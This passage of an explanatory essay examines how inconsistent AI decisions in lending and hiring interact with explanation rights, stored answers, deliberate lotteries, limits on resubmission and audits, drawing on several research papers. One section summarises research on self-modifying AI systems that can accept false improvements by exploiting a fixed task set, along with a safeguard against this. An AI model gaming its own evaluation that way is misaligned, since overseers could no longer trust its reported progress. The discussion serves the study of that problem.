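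Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, which according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a human makes the final decision with AI help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't mention scores or thresholds.

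It is debatable when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments that came into force in July postponed the obligations for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the postponement as covering Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, people have therefore had the right since August 2026. A lender could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are themselves in Chapter III, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles this, a refused applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

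In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, it isn't enough to tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The lender would have to give a reason such as "debts too high for income", but it doesn't have to say how much lower her debts should be.

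Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender bases its refusal partly on a credit score from a credit bureau. The notice must then include that score, the main factors that lowered it and the range of possible scores. The disclosed score is generally the bureau's, not the lender's own score of 57. Neither law requires the lender to reveal its threshold or offer a counterfactual explanation, so an American applicant may know her exact bureau score but not how close she came to approval.

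### Should applicants know that a rerun might succeed?

Neither the European nor the American rules clearly require a lender to disclose that it may give different answers to the same application. The Austrian case comes closest to such a requirement, because the court held that the agency had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had given the woman. That difference came from two scoring methods rather than two runs of the same method. An applicant who had been both refused and accepted on the same form could make a similar argument, but she would first have to discover the conflict herself.

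There is a good case for telling her without waiting for that. If the system would have accepted the same form on another run, "debts too high for income" doesn't fully explain the refusal, because her debts would have been the same. She may take the refusal as a judgment on her finances and spend a year changing them, when the result was partly chance. Advice that only gets her to the threshold would also mislead her.

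Silence also favours applicants who work with language models or whose software resubmits forms automatically. They will soon discover that a second attempt can succeed, while others will accept the first answer.

The objection is that a warning encourages people to try again, including the unqualified applicants who usually make up most of those refused. If reruns are free and one acceptance is enough to get the loan, the warning would probably make the lender's decisions worse overall.

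But this is an objection to letting people rerun their forms until one succeeds. Before the lender can disclose how much an applicant's result varies, it has to run her form several times, and it can then use all the answers itself. Suppose it runs each form three times and sends it to staff if the answers disagree. If scores varied as much as GPT-6 Luna's did on CVs, staff would review about 54% of applicants whose scores average 57 and 65% of those who average 62, but only about 2% of those who average 50 or 70. Staff would spend most of their time on cases near the boundary, where the system is least reliable.

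The applicant could then receive a notice saying that her result was close, that the system had given inconsistent answers and that a person would decide. This notice would disclose the variation without giving her a reason to resubmit the form. Telling her her exact chance of passing would be of little use to her, except for planning more attempts.

Disagreement between runs justifies a review but not an acceptance, because it shows only that the system can't settle the case. The review also has to add something, since a member of staff who only applies the same policy to the same form may produce one more uncertain opinion. Asking for a payslip or a corrected debt figure would do more to separate qualified applicants from unqualified ones. In the EU, people would also learn from a notice that the runs disagreed when their right to human intervention is most worth using.

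The lender should treat unstable acceptances the same way before announcing them, because reviewing only refusals would leave mistaken acceptances uncorrected.

Rerunning an unchanged application doesn't show how much a system's answers depend on wording. Telling applicants about this dependence is riskier than telling them that answers vary between reruns, because the lender can do the reruns for them but can't try every possible rewording. The lender could test a few neutral paraphrases and send the case to a person if the answers differ, without telling the applicant which wording did best.

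## Fixed answers and deliberate randomness

A lender that accepts one application and refuses another with the same facts seems to break a basic principle of fairness, that a decision-maker should treat like cases alike. Making every answer permanent would end this kind of inconsistency, but it would also lock in the unlucky answers. Some researchers argue that certain decisions should be more random, provided that the decision-maker introduces the randomness on purpose.

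### What treating like cases alike requires

People who ask an automated system to be consistent may want any of three things: the same answer when they submit the same form twice, the same answer to two wordings of the same facts, or the right answer, such as a loan approval for someone who would repay it.

A system can be consistent across reruns, consistent across rewordings, or accurate without being all three. A deterministic model gives the same answer on every rerun, but its answer may change when an applicant rewords her letter. A lender that refused everyone would be consistent across both reruns and rewordings but would wrongly reject every good borrower.

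Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, use a formal version of the principle. If *f*(*x*) is the pass probability of a form *x*, and *d* is the distance between two forms on a scale from 0 to 1, then any two forms must satisfy

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \alpha \cdot d(x, x') + \beta$$

The constants α and β set how strict the condition is. If α is 1 and β is 0, the chances of acceptance for two forms 0.02 apart can differ by at most two percentage points.

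This condition constrains only people's chances of passing. Two applicants with identical forms and a pass probability of 0.4 satisfy it, yet 48% of the time one gets a loan and the other doesn't. A fixed threshold of 60 always gives identical forms the same answer, but it gives opposite answers to forms that score 59.9 and 60, however similar they are. Wu and colleagues prove that any fixed yes-or-no rule gives opposite answers to some pairs of similar forms unless it accepts everyone or refuses everyone.

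### Storing answers and taking majorities

An applicant whose scores average about 59, with the spread that GPT-6 Luna showed on CVs, has a pass probability of about 0.4. The table compares the effects of different remedies on this applicant, on someone well below the boundary and on someone just above it.

| How the lender decides | Pass probability 0.1 | Pass probability 0.4 | Pass probability 0.6 |
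|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh run each time, up to five tries | 41% | 92% | 99% |
| First answer stored | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Majority of nine runs, one try | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |
| Majority of nine runs, up to five tries | 0.4% | 79% | Over 99% |

Taking a majority cuts the chance that the applicant far from the boundary succeeds within five tries from 41% to 0.4%. It does much less for the applicant closer to the boundary. Her chance on one try falls from 40% to 27%, but if she can ask for a new majority each time, her chance rises to 79% over five tries.

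More runs would help her lender only up to a point. A majority vote over 101 runs would accept her only about 2% of the time, but it would still accept someone with a pass probability of 0.49 about 42% of the time. Five tries would give that person a 93% chance of being accepted at least once. However many runs the lender uses, some applicants will be close enough to the boundary to gain from trying again.

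Storing the first answer prevents applicants from gaining anything by resubmitting, but it also makes the result of one random draw permanent. Of 100 applicants with a pass probability of 0.4, about 40 would get a permanent yes and 60 a permanent no, though nothing distinguishes the two groups. Among applicants with a probability of 0.6, whom the system would usually accept, 40% would get a permanent refusal.

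The lender does better if it combines the two remedies by running the form nine times and storing the majority answer. The chances then stay at 27% and 73% however often people resubmit. But a majority can't correct an error that the model makes on every run, so the lender will store that error.

### Near-duplicates

A stored answer is useful only if the lender recognises the case when the applicant resubmits it. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, by Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, gives the example of a spam filter that rejects spam 99% of the time but decides afresh for each copy. A spammer who sends 300 copies has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

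The filter can give every copy the same answer without a database by using a *hash function*, a calculation that turns each input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. Suppose a form has a pass probability of 0.4 and the lender's hash function turns it into 0.73. Since 0.73 is above 0.4, the lender refuses the form, and will do so every time that exact form is submitted. Across many different forms, the lender still accepts about the share that the original probabilities imply.

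However, adding one space to a form makes it a different input. Its hash might then be 0.22, and the lender would accept it. Cotter and colleagues point out that a spammer could get past the filter by sending many versions of a message that differ only in white space. Five such versions of the applicant's form would give her the same 92% chance as five fresh reruns.

They suggest grouping similar inputs first and giving each group a single number. Someone then has to decide what counts as similar. With fewer groups, the overall acceptance and error rates match the intended rates less closely.

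Wu and colleagues show the extremes of this trade-off. If every form has its own random number, two nearly identical applicants with a pass probability close to 0.5 get different answers about half the time. If the lender instead draws one random cut-off and uses it for everybody, applicants with pass probabilities of 0.40 and 0.41 get different answers only 1% of the time. But if 1,000 borderline applicants all had a pass probability of 0.4, the lender would accept all of them or none.

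As a compromise, the researchers use *locality-sensitive hashing*, which tends to give similar inputs the same number. By their formula, two forms at a distance of 0.02, each with a pass probability of 0.4, would get different answers about 1% of the time. Submitting five slightly altered copies would raise the applicant's 40% chance by at most 2.4 percentage points.

A lender that knows who is applying can use a simpler method and store its decision under the applicant's identity and verified facts, rather than the exact text. An applicant who changes only the white space or writes a livelier letter then gets the same answer, while a payslip showing a different income opens a new case. However, some rewordings deserve a new decision because the system misread an unclear first version. A human reviewer could check whether a new letter clears up a misunderstanding before the lender reopens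 the case.

### Model updates and borderline cases

A lender that stores its answers must also decide whether to keep them when it updates its model. If it deletes them, each update gives every refused applicant another draw. An applicant with a pass probability of 0.4 who reapplied after each of twelve monthly updates would almost certainly get a loan, even if no version was better than the last. If the lender keeps the answers, people whom the old model wrongly refused don't benefit from a better one.

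The lender could avoid both problems by rerunning the refused cases itself after an important update, taking the majority answer for each, and contacting the people whose answer had changed. This would help everyone the old model had wrongly refused, including those who would never have thought to reapply.

The lender could also send cases to staff when the runs disagree, as suggested in the previous section. With a pass probability of 0.4, three runs disagree 72% of the time, so staff would see most applicants like her. But the lender must store the referral too. Otherwise she could withdraw and resubmit until all three runs happened to accept her. The chance of that is 6.4% on each try and 28% over five tries.

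Human reviewers are inconsistent as well. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, cite research showing that judges often disagree about the same case, and that they disagree with their own earlier decisions on similar ones. A reviewer's decision on a given set of facts should therefore be final. Otherwise, applicants will have a reason to keep asking for a different reviewer.

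### Randomness that deters gaming

Randomness can be an advantage in strategic classification, although the discussion so far has treated it as a defect. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a lender that publishes a chance of acceptance for every possible form and commits to those chances.

In one of their examples, half of a lender's applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can fake a qualified form at a cost equal to half the value of being accepted. If the lender accepts only forms that look qualified, every unqualified applicant fakes one, and the lender is right about 50% of applicants. If it also accepts, at random, half of the forms that look unqualified, faking raises an applicant's chance of acceptance only from 50% to 100%. That gain equals the cost of faking, so nobody has a reason to fake. The lender is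 then right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% of the total.

The same method works with scores, as long as the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of faking. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and inflating her score costs her 0.1 per point. The lender can raise the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points for each point of score, from 0% at 55 to 100% at 65. An applicant whose true score is 57 has a 20% chance. Inflating her score to 60 would raise her chance by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 to her, but it would also cost her 0.3, so she would gain nothing.

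Braverman and Garg prove that, for decisions based on a single score, a rule that gives nobody a reason to fake is the most efficient, under fairly ordinary assumptions about how much effort faking takes. They measure efficiency by accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on looking better. In the example, someone who truly scores 62 still has a 30% chance of refusal under such a rule. A fixed threshold of 70 would let in everyone who truly scores above 60, but most of them would have to inflate their scores to reach it.

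This is closely related to treating like cases alike. Suppose the distance between two forms is the cost of turning one into the other. Then the condition that Wu and colleagues use, with α = 1 and β = 0, means that no one can gain by manipulating their form.

Accidental noise can have the same effect. With GPT-6 Luna's spread, one more point raises the pass probability by at most 9.7 percentage points, just below the 10 needed to make a lie worthwhile. But this holds only for a single attempt. If the applicant who averages 57 has two attempts, inflating her form by one point raises her overall chance from 41% to 53%, which is enough to make the lie worthwhile.

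Braverman and Garg see two obstacles to using such rules. Some laws may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. The lender also has a reason to break its promise. Once it knows nobody is faking, it could make more accurate decisions by switching to a sharp threshold at 60, and applicants who expected this would start faking again. The researchers prove that every randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one has this weakness. They suggest giving lenders less precise information instead, because it is easier to restrict what a lender sees than to make it ignore what it knows.

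### Choosing between two rules at random

Geary and Gouk (2026), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to rules with many inputs. Their decision-maker announces a set of rules and picks one at random for each decision. Suppose a lender tosses a coin between a rule based on payslips and a rule based on bank statements, and a loan is worth $2,000 to an unqualified applicant. Geary and Gouk identify three ways in which the coin toss discourages gaming:

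- *Dilution*. A fake payslip costs $800 and a fake bank statement $1,700. The applicant would buy either if it guaranteed a loan, but the two together cost more than the loan is worth. He buys only the payslip and has half a chance instead of a certainty.
- *Deterrence*. Each fake costs $1,500. This is a good price for a certain loan, but half a chance is worth only $1,000, so he buys neither.
- *Settling*. His real payslip already satisfies one rule, and a fake bank statement costs $1,500. He has half a chance for nothing, and the other half is worth only $1,000, so he submits his true documents.

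The coin toss can also hurt qualified people who would have passed if the lender had always used the same rule. It therefore works best when most people in these situations are unqualified. Geary and Gouk recommend combining individually accurate rules that people would have to game in different ways.

In the paper's introductory example, people are spread along a line, with the unqualified in the middle and the qualified on both sides. A single cut-off excludes many of the qualified people on one side, and all the unqualified people can cross it. The best single cut-off is wrong 61% of the time. A coin toss between two cut-offs, one on each side of the middle group, is wrong 50% of the time, because each unqualified person can cross only one of them. Refusing everyone would also be wrong 50% of the time, so this example shows how dilution works but not that randomizing is useful. A second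 artificial example is more encouraging, because deterrence reduced the error rate from 43% to 34%.

Geary and Gouk also simulated gaming on three real datasets, covering card fraud, consumer credit and houses. They varied the difficulty of gaming and compared a random mixture of two decision trees with the best single tree. The mixture's largest gains in accuracy were 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively, each measured on a single split of the data. Choosing between trees at random made no difference when gaming was so hard that nobody did it, and both methods did no better than guessing when it was so easy that everybody did. Adding more than two trees helped little.

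The researchers then compared this open coin toss with a fixed rule that the decision-maker keeps secret. Simulated applicants told one another their results, and 5% of these reports were wrong. At first, the secret rule did at least as well as the coin toss, and on the credit and housing data it did much better. But on the fraud data, its accuracy fell below that of the coin toss within 100 pooled reports. The coin toss doesn't depend on secrecy, because sharing results doesn't help applicants predict it. This weakens the case for the partial disclosures in the previous section, which work only while applicants hold mistaken beliefs about the rule.

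### One draw per case

In Geary and Gouk's model, the decision-maker draws again for every decision. This works if each applicant gets only one decision. If he can resubmit, the chance that *k* tosses all select the rule he can't pass is (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>. After five tries, half a chance has become

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 97\%$$

All three kinds of protection then disappear. The man who bought a fake payslip for $800 nearly always gets his loan. The man who wouldn't pay $1,500 for half a chance now has reason to, because three tries with one fake give him an 87.5% chance, worth $1,750. The man who settled for half a chance now has a 97% chance without faking anything. The lender accepts nearly everyone whom either rule would accept, so it is more lenient than if it had announced one rule and kept to it. In Braverman and Garg's example, five tries would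 reduce the lender's accuracy from 75% to 52%.

The lender should therefore toss the coin once for each case and keep the result. But if it keeps only the choice of rule, an applicant whose fake payslip is turned down can conclude that the lender is using the bank-statement rule for him, and fake a statement next. For the man whose fake payslip costs $800 and fake statement $1,700, this plan always ends in a loan and has an expected gain of $350, compared with $200 for faking the payslip alone. So the lender should also store its answer, and reopen the case only when it has verified a change.

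Privacy engineers have dealt with a similar problem. *Randomised response* is a survey method from the 1960s for asking embarrassing questions. The respondent secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, a second toss decides whether to answer yes or no. Each person has a 75% chance of giving the true answer, so the researcher can estimate the overall rate, but nobody can be sure whether any one respondent's answer is true.

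This protection fails if the researcher keeps asking. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, calculate that if someone answers yes 75 times out of 100 with new coins each time, the chance that the truth is no is about 1.4 in a trillion trillion. RAPPOR, which they designed to collect statistics from users of Google's Chrome browser, therefore randomises each person's answer once, stores it, and uses it permanently in place of the true one. (It also adds fresh noise to each report, so that nobody can use the stored answer to track the user. A lender that already knows who is applying has no need for this.)

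When a user's true value changes, RAPPOR draws a new answer, and if the value changes back, it reuses the old one. Lenders could follow this model by keeping one draw for each set of verified facts. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the protection weakens when successive values are related. In an extreme case, users report their age in days, so the value changes every day. Similarly, a borrower whose verified income rose by a few dollars each week could collect a new draw each time, so the lender should require a large enough change in income before making a new draw.

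### Lotteries for scarce places

Deterring gaming is a practical reason for randomness. A separate argument is that fairness itself may require a lottery when something is scarce.

A lender with plenty of money can treat two equally good borrowers alike by lending to both. An employer with one interview place and two equally good candidates has to turn one away. It can give them equal chances or choose by something irrelevant, such as who applied first.

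Jain and colleagues base their case for lotteries on the work of the philosopher John Broome. In his account, a person has a *claim* to something if fairness requires that she have it, because of her need, merit or desert. When several people have equal claims to something they can't share, giving it to one of them outright ignores the others' claims. A lottery gives each of them a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He argues that if people with equal claims should have equal chances, it would be strange for someone whose claim is only slightly weaker to have none. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery for unequal claims, in which people with stronger claims have better chances.

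In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman warned that if many employers use the same algorithm, it may exclude the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, report that Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to randomise. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* provides some evidence that one vendor's algorithms can have unequal effects on a large scale. It analysed 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by such algorithms. Of the applications from Black candidates, 25.87% went to positions where the outcomes had an adverse impact on Black applicants by American employment standards. This doesn't show that randomising would have reduced the harm.

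Jain and colleagues add that predictions are too uncertain to justify sharp distinctions. In one widely used census dataset, 95% of people have recorded features that match those of both high and low earners. Models with about the same accuracy may also rank the same person quite differently. An employer that picks one model and applies it to everyone has made an arbitrary choice too, even if the model never changes its answers.

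The researchers recommend a lottery for only some of the places. If 400 people applied for 100 places, for example, the top 50 would get in automatically, and the next 100 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 50. The researchers tested this on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Such a lottery lowered the share of places that went to those people by only 0.8%. In a separate simulation with at least three decision-makers, randomization reduced the share of people whom all of them refused by more than 20%, while lowering the expected benefit by about 2%.

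The lottery reduced the benefit even less when it focused on people the models disagreed about. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People ranked high enough by all 11 got a place, and the others had a chance proportional to the number of versions that ranked them high enough. With one type of model, this reduced the benefit by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size near the boundary.

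### Objections to lotteries

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a very unfair result when some claims are much stronger than others. Jain and colleagues adapt his objection to two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would sometimes give the kidney to the second patient. Limiting the lottery to people near the boundary largely avoids this problem.

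Hedden and Raghavan have deeper doubts about lotteries. Job candidates are rarely equally deserving, and Broome, they note, offers no real argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible. Fairness may instead require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if a weighted lottery were ideal, some lotteries could be worse than none. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one outright is closer to that ideal than tossing a fair coin.

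They also question whether randomising reduces exclusion. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whatever method employers use. Jain and colleagues reach a different result partly because, in their model, one person can win places from several decision-makers while another wins none. That is realistic for interviews but less so for jobs, since most people can accept only one. Lotteries may therefore spread interviews more widely without reducing how many people end up unemployed.

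The argument from scarcity doesn't apply to every decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how she compares with other defendants. The argument also doesn't apply to an age check, since admitting one 17-year-old takes nothing from another, or to a lender that can accept everyone who qualifies. Such a lender might randomise to deter gaming, but it couldn't justify randomising by a shortage of loans.

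Accidental variation between reruns of a system does not count as a fair lottery either. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for deliberate randomness, because human biases can concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups and nothing matches people's chances to the strength of their claims. Nothing ensures that variation caused by a busy server matches chances to claims either.

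### Designing and announcing the draw

Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, already use partial lotteries. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, explain that the lotteries usually have three tiers. The best proposals get funding automatically, the weakest get none, and those in the middle have equal chances. One benefit is that panels spend less time arguing over tiny differences in quality.

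But this design replaces one sharp boundary with two. Suppose a funder has two awards for eight proposals. One proposal wins outright, and two others each have a 50% chance of the second award. If one reviewer gives a fourth proposal one more point, it may join the lottery, raising its chance from zero to a third. In real review data from two AI conferences and the Swiss foundation, a one-point change in a single review could shift a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points. Applicants near the edge of a tier would have a strong reason to dispute a single point.

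Goldberg and colleagues propose letting the chance rise steadily with the score instead:

$$p_i = \min\{1, \max\{0, \; w u_i + b\}\}$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is a proposal's score, *w* sets how quickly the chance rises with the score, and the funder chooses *b* so that the chances add up to the number of awards. In one example with four candidates and two awards, *w* is 2 and *b* is −0.6. Candidates with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 have chances of 20% and 80%, the strongest candidate is certain to win, and the weakest is certain to lose. This rule has the same shape as the gradual rule that deterred gaming in the loan example, and it similarly keeps small changes in the score from bringing large rewards.

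A funder or employer could also run such a lottery in secret. If people are owed only a real chance, a secret draw seems to give them that. Secrecy would also spare the organisation from defending random selection to people who dislike it.

The case for announcing the lottery is stronger. A lottery can't deter gaming unless people know about it. Cotter and colleagues note that participants often accept a lottery as fair, whatever their own result, if they think the mechanism is fair, and they can't judge a mechanism they don't know exists. Secrecy would also let an employer favour a friend and claim the choice was random. Geary and Gouk suggest that randomness may need to be audited or publicly verifiable for people to believe in it. For example, an employer could publish a numbered list of anonymous applications with each one's chance of selection, then use the result of a later public lottery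 to pick the winners.

Announcing a lottery would encourage repeated entries only if each entry got a new draw. Keeping one draw per case removes that incentive. The system should also tell losing candidates that they lost by chance, so that they don't take the result as a judgment on their applications.

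## Limits, prices and checks on repeated attempts

A stored answer makes reruns pointless, but the lender must still decide how often to consider new facts, new wording and new claims. It can limit the number of attempts, charge for them, raise the threshold to account for them, or check what people submit. Each measure stops some of the six kinds of resubmission and hurts some honest applicants.

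| Measure | What it mainly stops | Honest people it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | Long series of any kind, especially reruns, rewordings and test queries | People who waste attempts on failed uploads or get their documents one at a time |
| Waiting period | Quick reruns, rewordings and test queries | People with an urgent need and a simple error to correct |
| Fee | Reruns and rewordings with little chance of success, long series of test queries | People with little money |
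| Counting all attempts together | Reruns, and rewordings of the same facts | People whose early attempts rested on wrong data |
| Requiring a stated change | Reruns, most rewordings | People with a correct form and bad luck |
| Another method or a human | Reruns, and rewordings aimed at one model | People who lack the other evidence or can't wait |
| Audits | False facts | People whose true circumstances are hard to document |

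### Limits, waiting periods and fees

A limit on attempts is easy to explain, but it treats an applicant who corrects a debt figure the same as one who resubmits without new evidence and hopes for a different result. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 71% of those accepted were qualified when the limit was two attempts, compared with 38% when it was ten. The lender could get most of that benefit with less harm to honest applicants by counting only attempts without new evidence toward the limit.

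A waiting period between applications lengthens the time it takes to be accepted by luck. An applicant who has a 5% chance of passing each time and can apply once a month will wait 20 months on average for a lucky acceptance. But if a lender misreads a qualified applicant's payslip, a month's wait could make her lose a house, so corrections should be exempt from the waiting period.

A fee works differently because its effect depends on the applicant's chances. Suppose a loan is worth $500 to each applicant. An attempt with a 5% chance of success is worth $25, and one with an 80% chance is worth $400, so a $30 fee would deter only the first applicant. If the chance stays the same on every attempt, a fee that doesn't deter someone from the first rerun won't deter them from the tenth, unless they run out of money. The main objection to fees is that $30 means more to a poor applicant than to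 a rich one. A fee also lets the lender earn money from its own mistakes. Refunding the fee to everyone the lender eventually accepts would reduce both problems.

Requiring applicants to state what has changed directly targets reruns, but it favors dishonest applicants unless the lender checks the answers. Anyone can claim to have had a raise. Someone whose form was correct from the start has no change to report and needs another route, such as a review by staff or a different kind of evidence.

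### Raising the threshold

The lender could instead let people retry and set a higher threshold for everyone. If it allows *k* independent attempts and wants an unqualified applicant's overall chance of acceptance to stay at *a*, the chance on each attempt must be

$$q = 1 - (1 - a)^{1/k}$$

With *a* at 5% and five attempts, *q* is about 1%. How far the threshold must rise depends on the noise. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with GPT-6 Luna's spread of 4.11 points. At a threshold of 60, an unqualified applicant who averages 53.2 passes 5% of the time, and a qualified one who averages 63.5 passes 80% of the time. The table shows what happens to the qualified applicant as the lender allows more attempts and raises the threshold to match.

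| Attempts allowed | Threshold | Qualified applicant passes on one try | Qualified applicant passes within all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 61.3 | 70% | 91% |
| 5 | 62.8 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | 63.8 | 47% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 65.9 | 28% | Over 99% |

This would be a good policy if everyone used all five attempts. The lender would accept 197 of the 200 qualified applicants, up from 160 under a single attempt, and still only 40 of the 800 unqualified ones. But people who don't reapply after a rejection are worse off because others do. If none of the qualified applicants reapplied, the lender would accept only 113 of them.

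The correction also assumes that errors vary between attempts. If they repeat, the higher threshold turns away qualified applicants for no benefit.

### Counting every result

The lender could run each form five times and average the scores. If the threshold stayed at 60, the qualified applicant would pass 97% of the time and the unqualified one almost never. This uses the same five runs as before, but the low scores count too. Some American universities similarly ask for all of an applicant's test scores.

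*Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) works out how an employer should combine several noisy tests of one candidate. Candidates are either skilled or unskilled, and each test gives the wrong answer with the same probability. If half of the candidates are skilled, and hiring an unskilled candidate is as bad as rejecting a skilled one, the most accurate rule for a fixed number of tests is to follow the majority of the results.

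An employer that can decide after each test whether to continue does better. It starts with the odds that a candidate is skilled, raises them after each pass and lowers them after each failure. It hires the candidate when the odds reach a set level and rejects the candidate when the odds fall below a new candidate's.

Suppose tests are wrong a third of the time and half of the candidates are skilled. If an employer gives every candidate three tests and hires only those who pass all three, 89% of its hires will be skilled. It will hire 30% of skilled candidates and use 18 tests per hire. If it instead keeps testing each candidate, hiring once passes outnumber failures by three and rejecting once failures outnumber passes by one, 89% of its hires will still be skilled, but it will hire 53% of skilled candidates and use about nine tests per hire. This second rule counts failures as well as passes,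 unlike a system that lets an applicant resubmit until she passes.

Cohen, Lipton and Mansour also show that an employer can't treat two groups the same way and get the same results if its tests are noisier for one of them. Suppose the test is wrong 10% of the time for one group and 30% for the other. If applicants must pass at least two of three tests, 97% of skilled people in the first group succeed, compared with 78% in the second. Using the same majority rule, the second group would need 21 tests per person to reach the first group's rate. A single limit on attempts can therefore be unfair to people whose applications the system reads less reliably, such as those with unusual work histories.

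### Leaderboards and rising thresholds

Machine learning competitions have a similar problem. Competitors submit models, the organisers score them on a hidden set of test cases, and a public leaderboard shows the results. A competitor who submits often enough can keep whatever small changes happen to raise the score on those cases, even if those changes make the model no better on new ones.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the *Ladder mechanism*, which reveals a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the best score is 80.0 and the margin is 1 point. Models that score 80.4 and 79.1 both leave the leaderboard at 80.0, so the competitor can't tell which change was better. A model that scores 81.5 gets a new entry.

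A lender could use the same idea by showing the applicant who scored 57 a new score only after she gained at least five points. She then couldn't work out the formula by adding $1,000 to her income and then to her debts. But she would still learn whether each form passed, so she could search for the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a form that passed and one that failed. The Ladder also doesn't prevent lucky acceptances, and an honest applicant wouldn't see that paying off $2,000 of debt had helped.

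A 2026 result goes further by limiting what people can gain from the decisions themselves. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that do better on a fixed set of tasks. Their method, REUSE, reveals only which change it accepted, if any. It also demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances and with *K* candidates per round, each candidate gets this share of the total permitted error α:

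$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial term and the powers of *K* count every possible history of decisions up to this point, because later candidates may have exploited any of them. Suppose α is 5%, there are eight candidates per round, and half of each share goes to the acceptance test. If the old and new versions get different results on 100 tasks, a candidate must win at least 67 of them in the first round, and at least 80 in the tenth round after two acceptances. The researchers prove that, for one class of threshold rules, growth of roughly this kind is unavoidable if the system is to keep out false improvements forever.

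One test of REUSE used a forest-type classification task, with 200 rounds per run. On a set of 2,000 examples, the simple rule of accepting whichever candidate scored best made 75 false acceptances in 30 runs, about 19% of all its acceptances. REUSE made none, and its final systems improved by 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for the simple rule. Dividing the permitted error equally among all possible comparisons also prevented false acceptances, but the systems improved by only 2.35 points.

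A lender could also use a rising threshold like this for loan applicants. In the earlier example, it could set the threshold at 60.4 for the first attempt and 64.7 for the next four. The unqualified applicant's overall chance of passing would stay at 5%. The qualified applicant would have a 77% chance of passing on her first try and a 97% chance within five, so people who apply once would lose very little. However, the lender would have to know which attempts were first attempts, and anyone who could pose as a new applicant would get the lower threshold again.

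### Auditing accepted applications

None of these measures catches someone who invents a higher income and passes on the first try, but an audit can. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, by Estornell, Chen and colleagues, models a lender that announces it will check a certain share of applications. Applicants can lie, really improve or do neither. Those caught lying lose the loan and pay a fine.

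If a loan is worth *u* to an applicant, improving costs *r* and the fine is *C*, she prefers improving to lying when the chance of an audit is at least

$$\frac{r}{u + C}$$

If a loan is worth $1,000, an improvement costs $300 and the fine for lying is $500, an applicant who can improve gains nothing by lying instead once the chance of being caught reaches 20%. An applicant who has no way to improve will lie unless that chance is at least 67%, which is *u*/(*u* + *C*) for a loan worth *u* and a fine of *C*.

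Estornell and colleagues prove that the lender should audit all accepted applications with equal probability, whether it wants to maximise its own returns or the number of people who improve. Otherwise, liars will imitate whichever kind of accepted application the lender checks least. Estornell and colleagues also find that a lender that cares only about its returns may want to spend much of its audit budget on subsidies for real improvement.

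The model assumes each person applies only once, but audits deter lying less when people can resubmit. Suppose a liar who is caught can pay the fine and reapply until an application isn't audited. With a 20% audit rate, he will pay $125 in fines on average and always get the loan eventually, for an average net gain of $875. Improving would have gained him only $700. The lender would have to audit 37.5% of applications to make improving as attractive as lying. It would spend less by recording who has failed an audit and checking all of that person's later applications.

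### Unlimited resubmission in Medicare

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing a system with no limit on repeated requests. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Private contractors use AI to help review doctors' requests for procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis and some nerve stimulators. Doctors can skip the request, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

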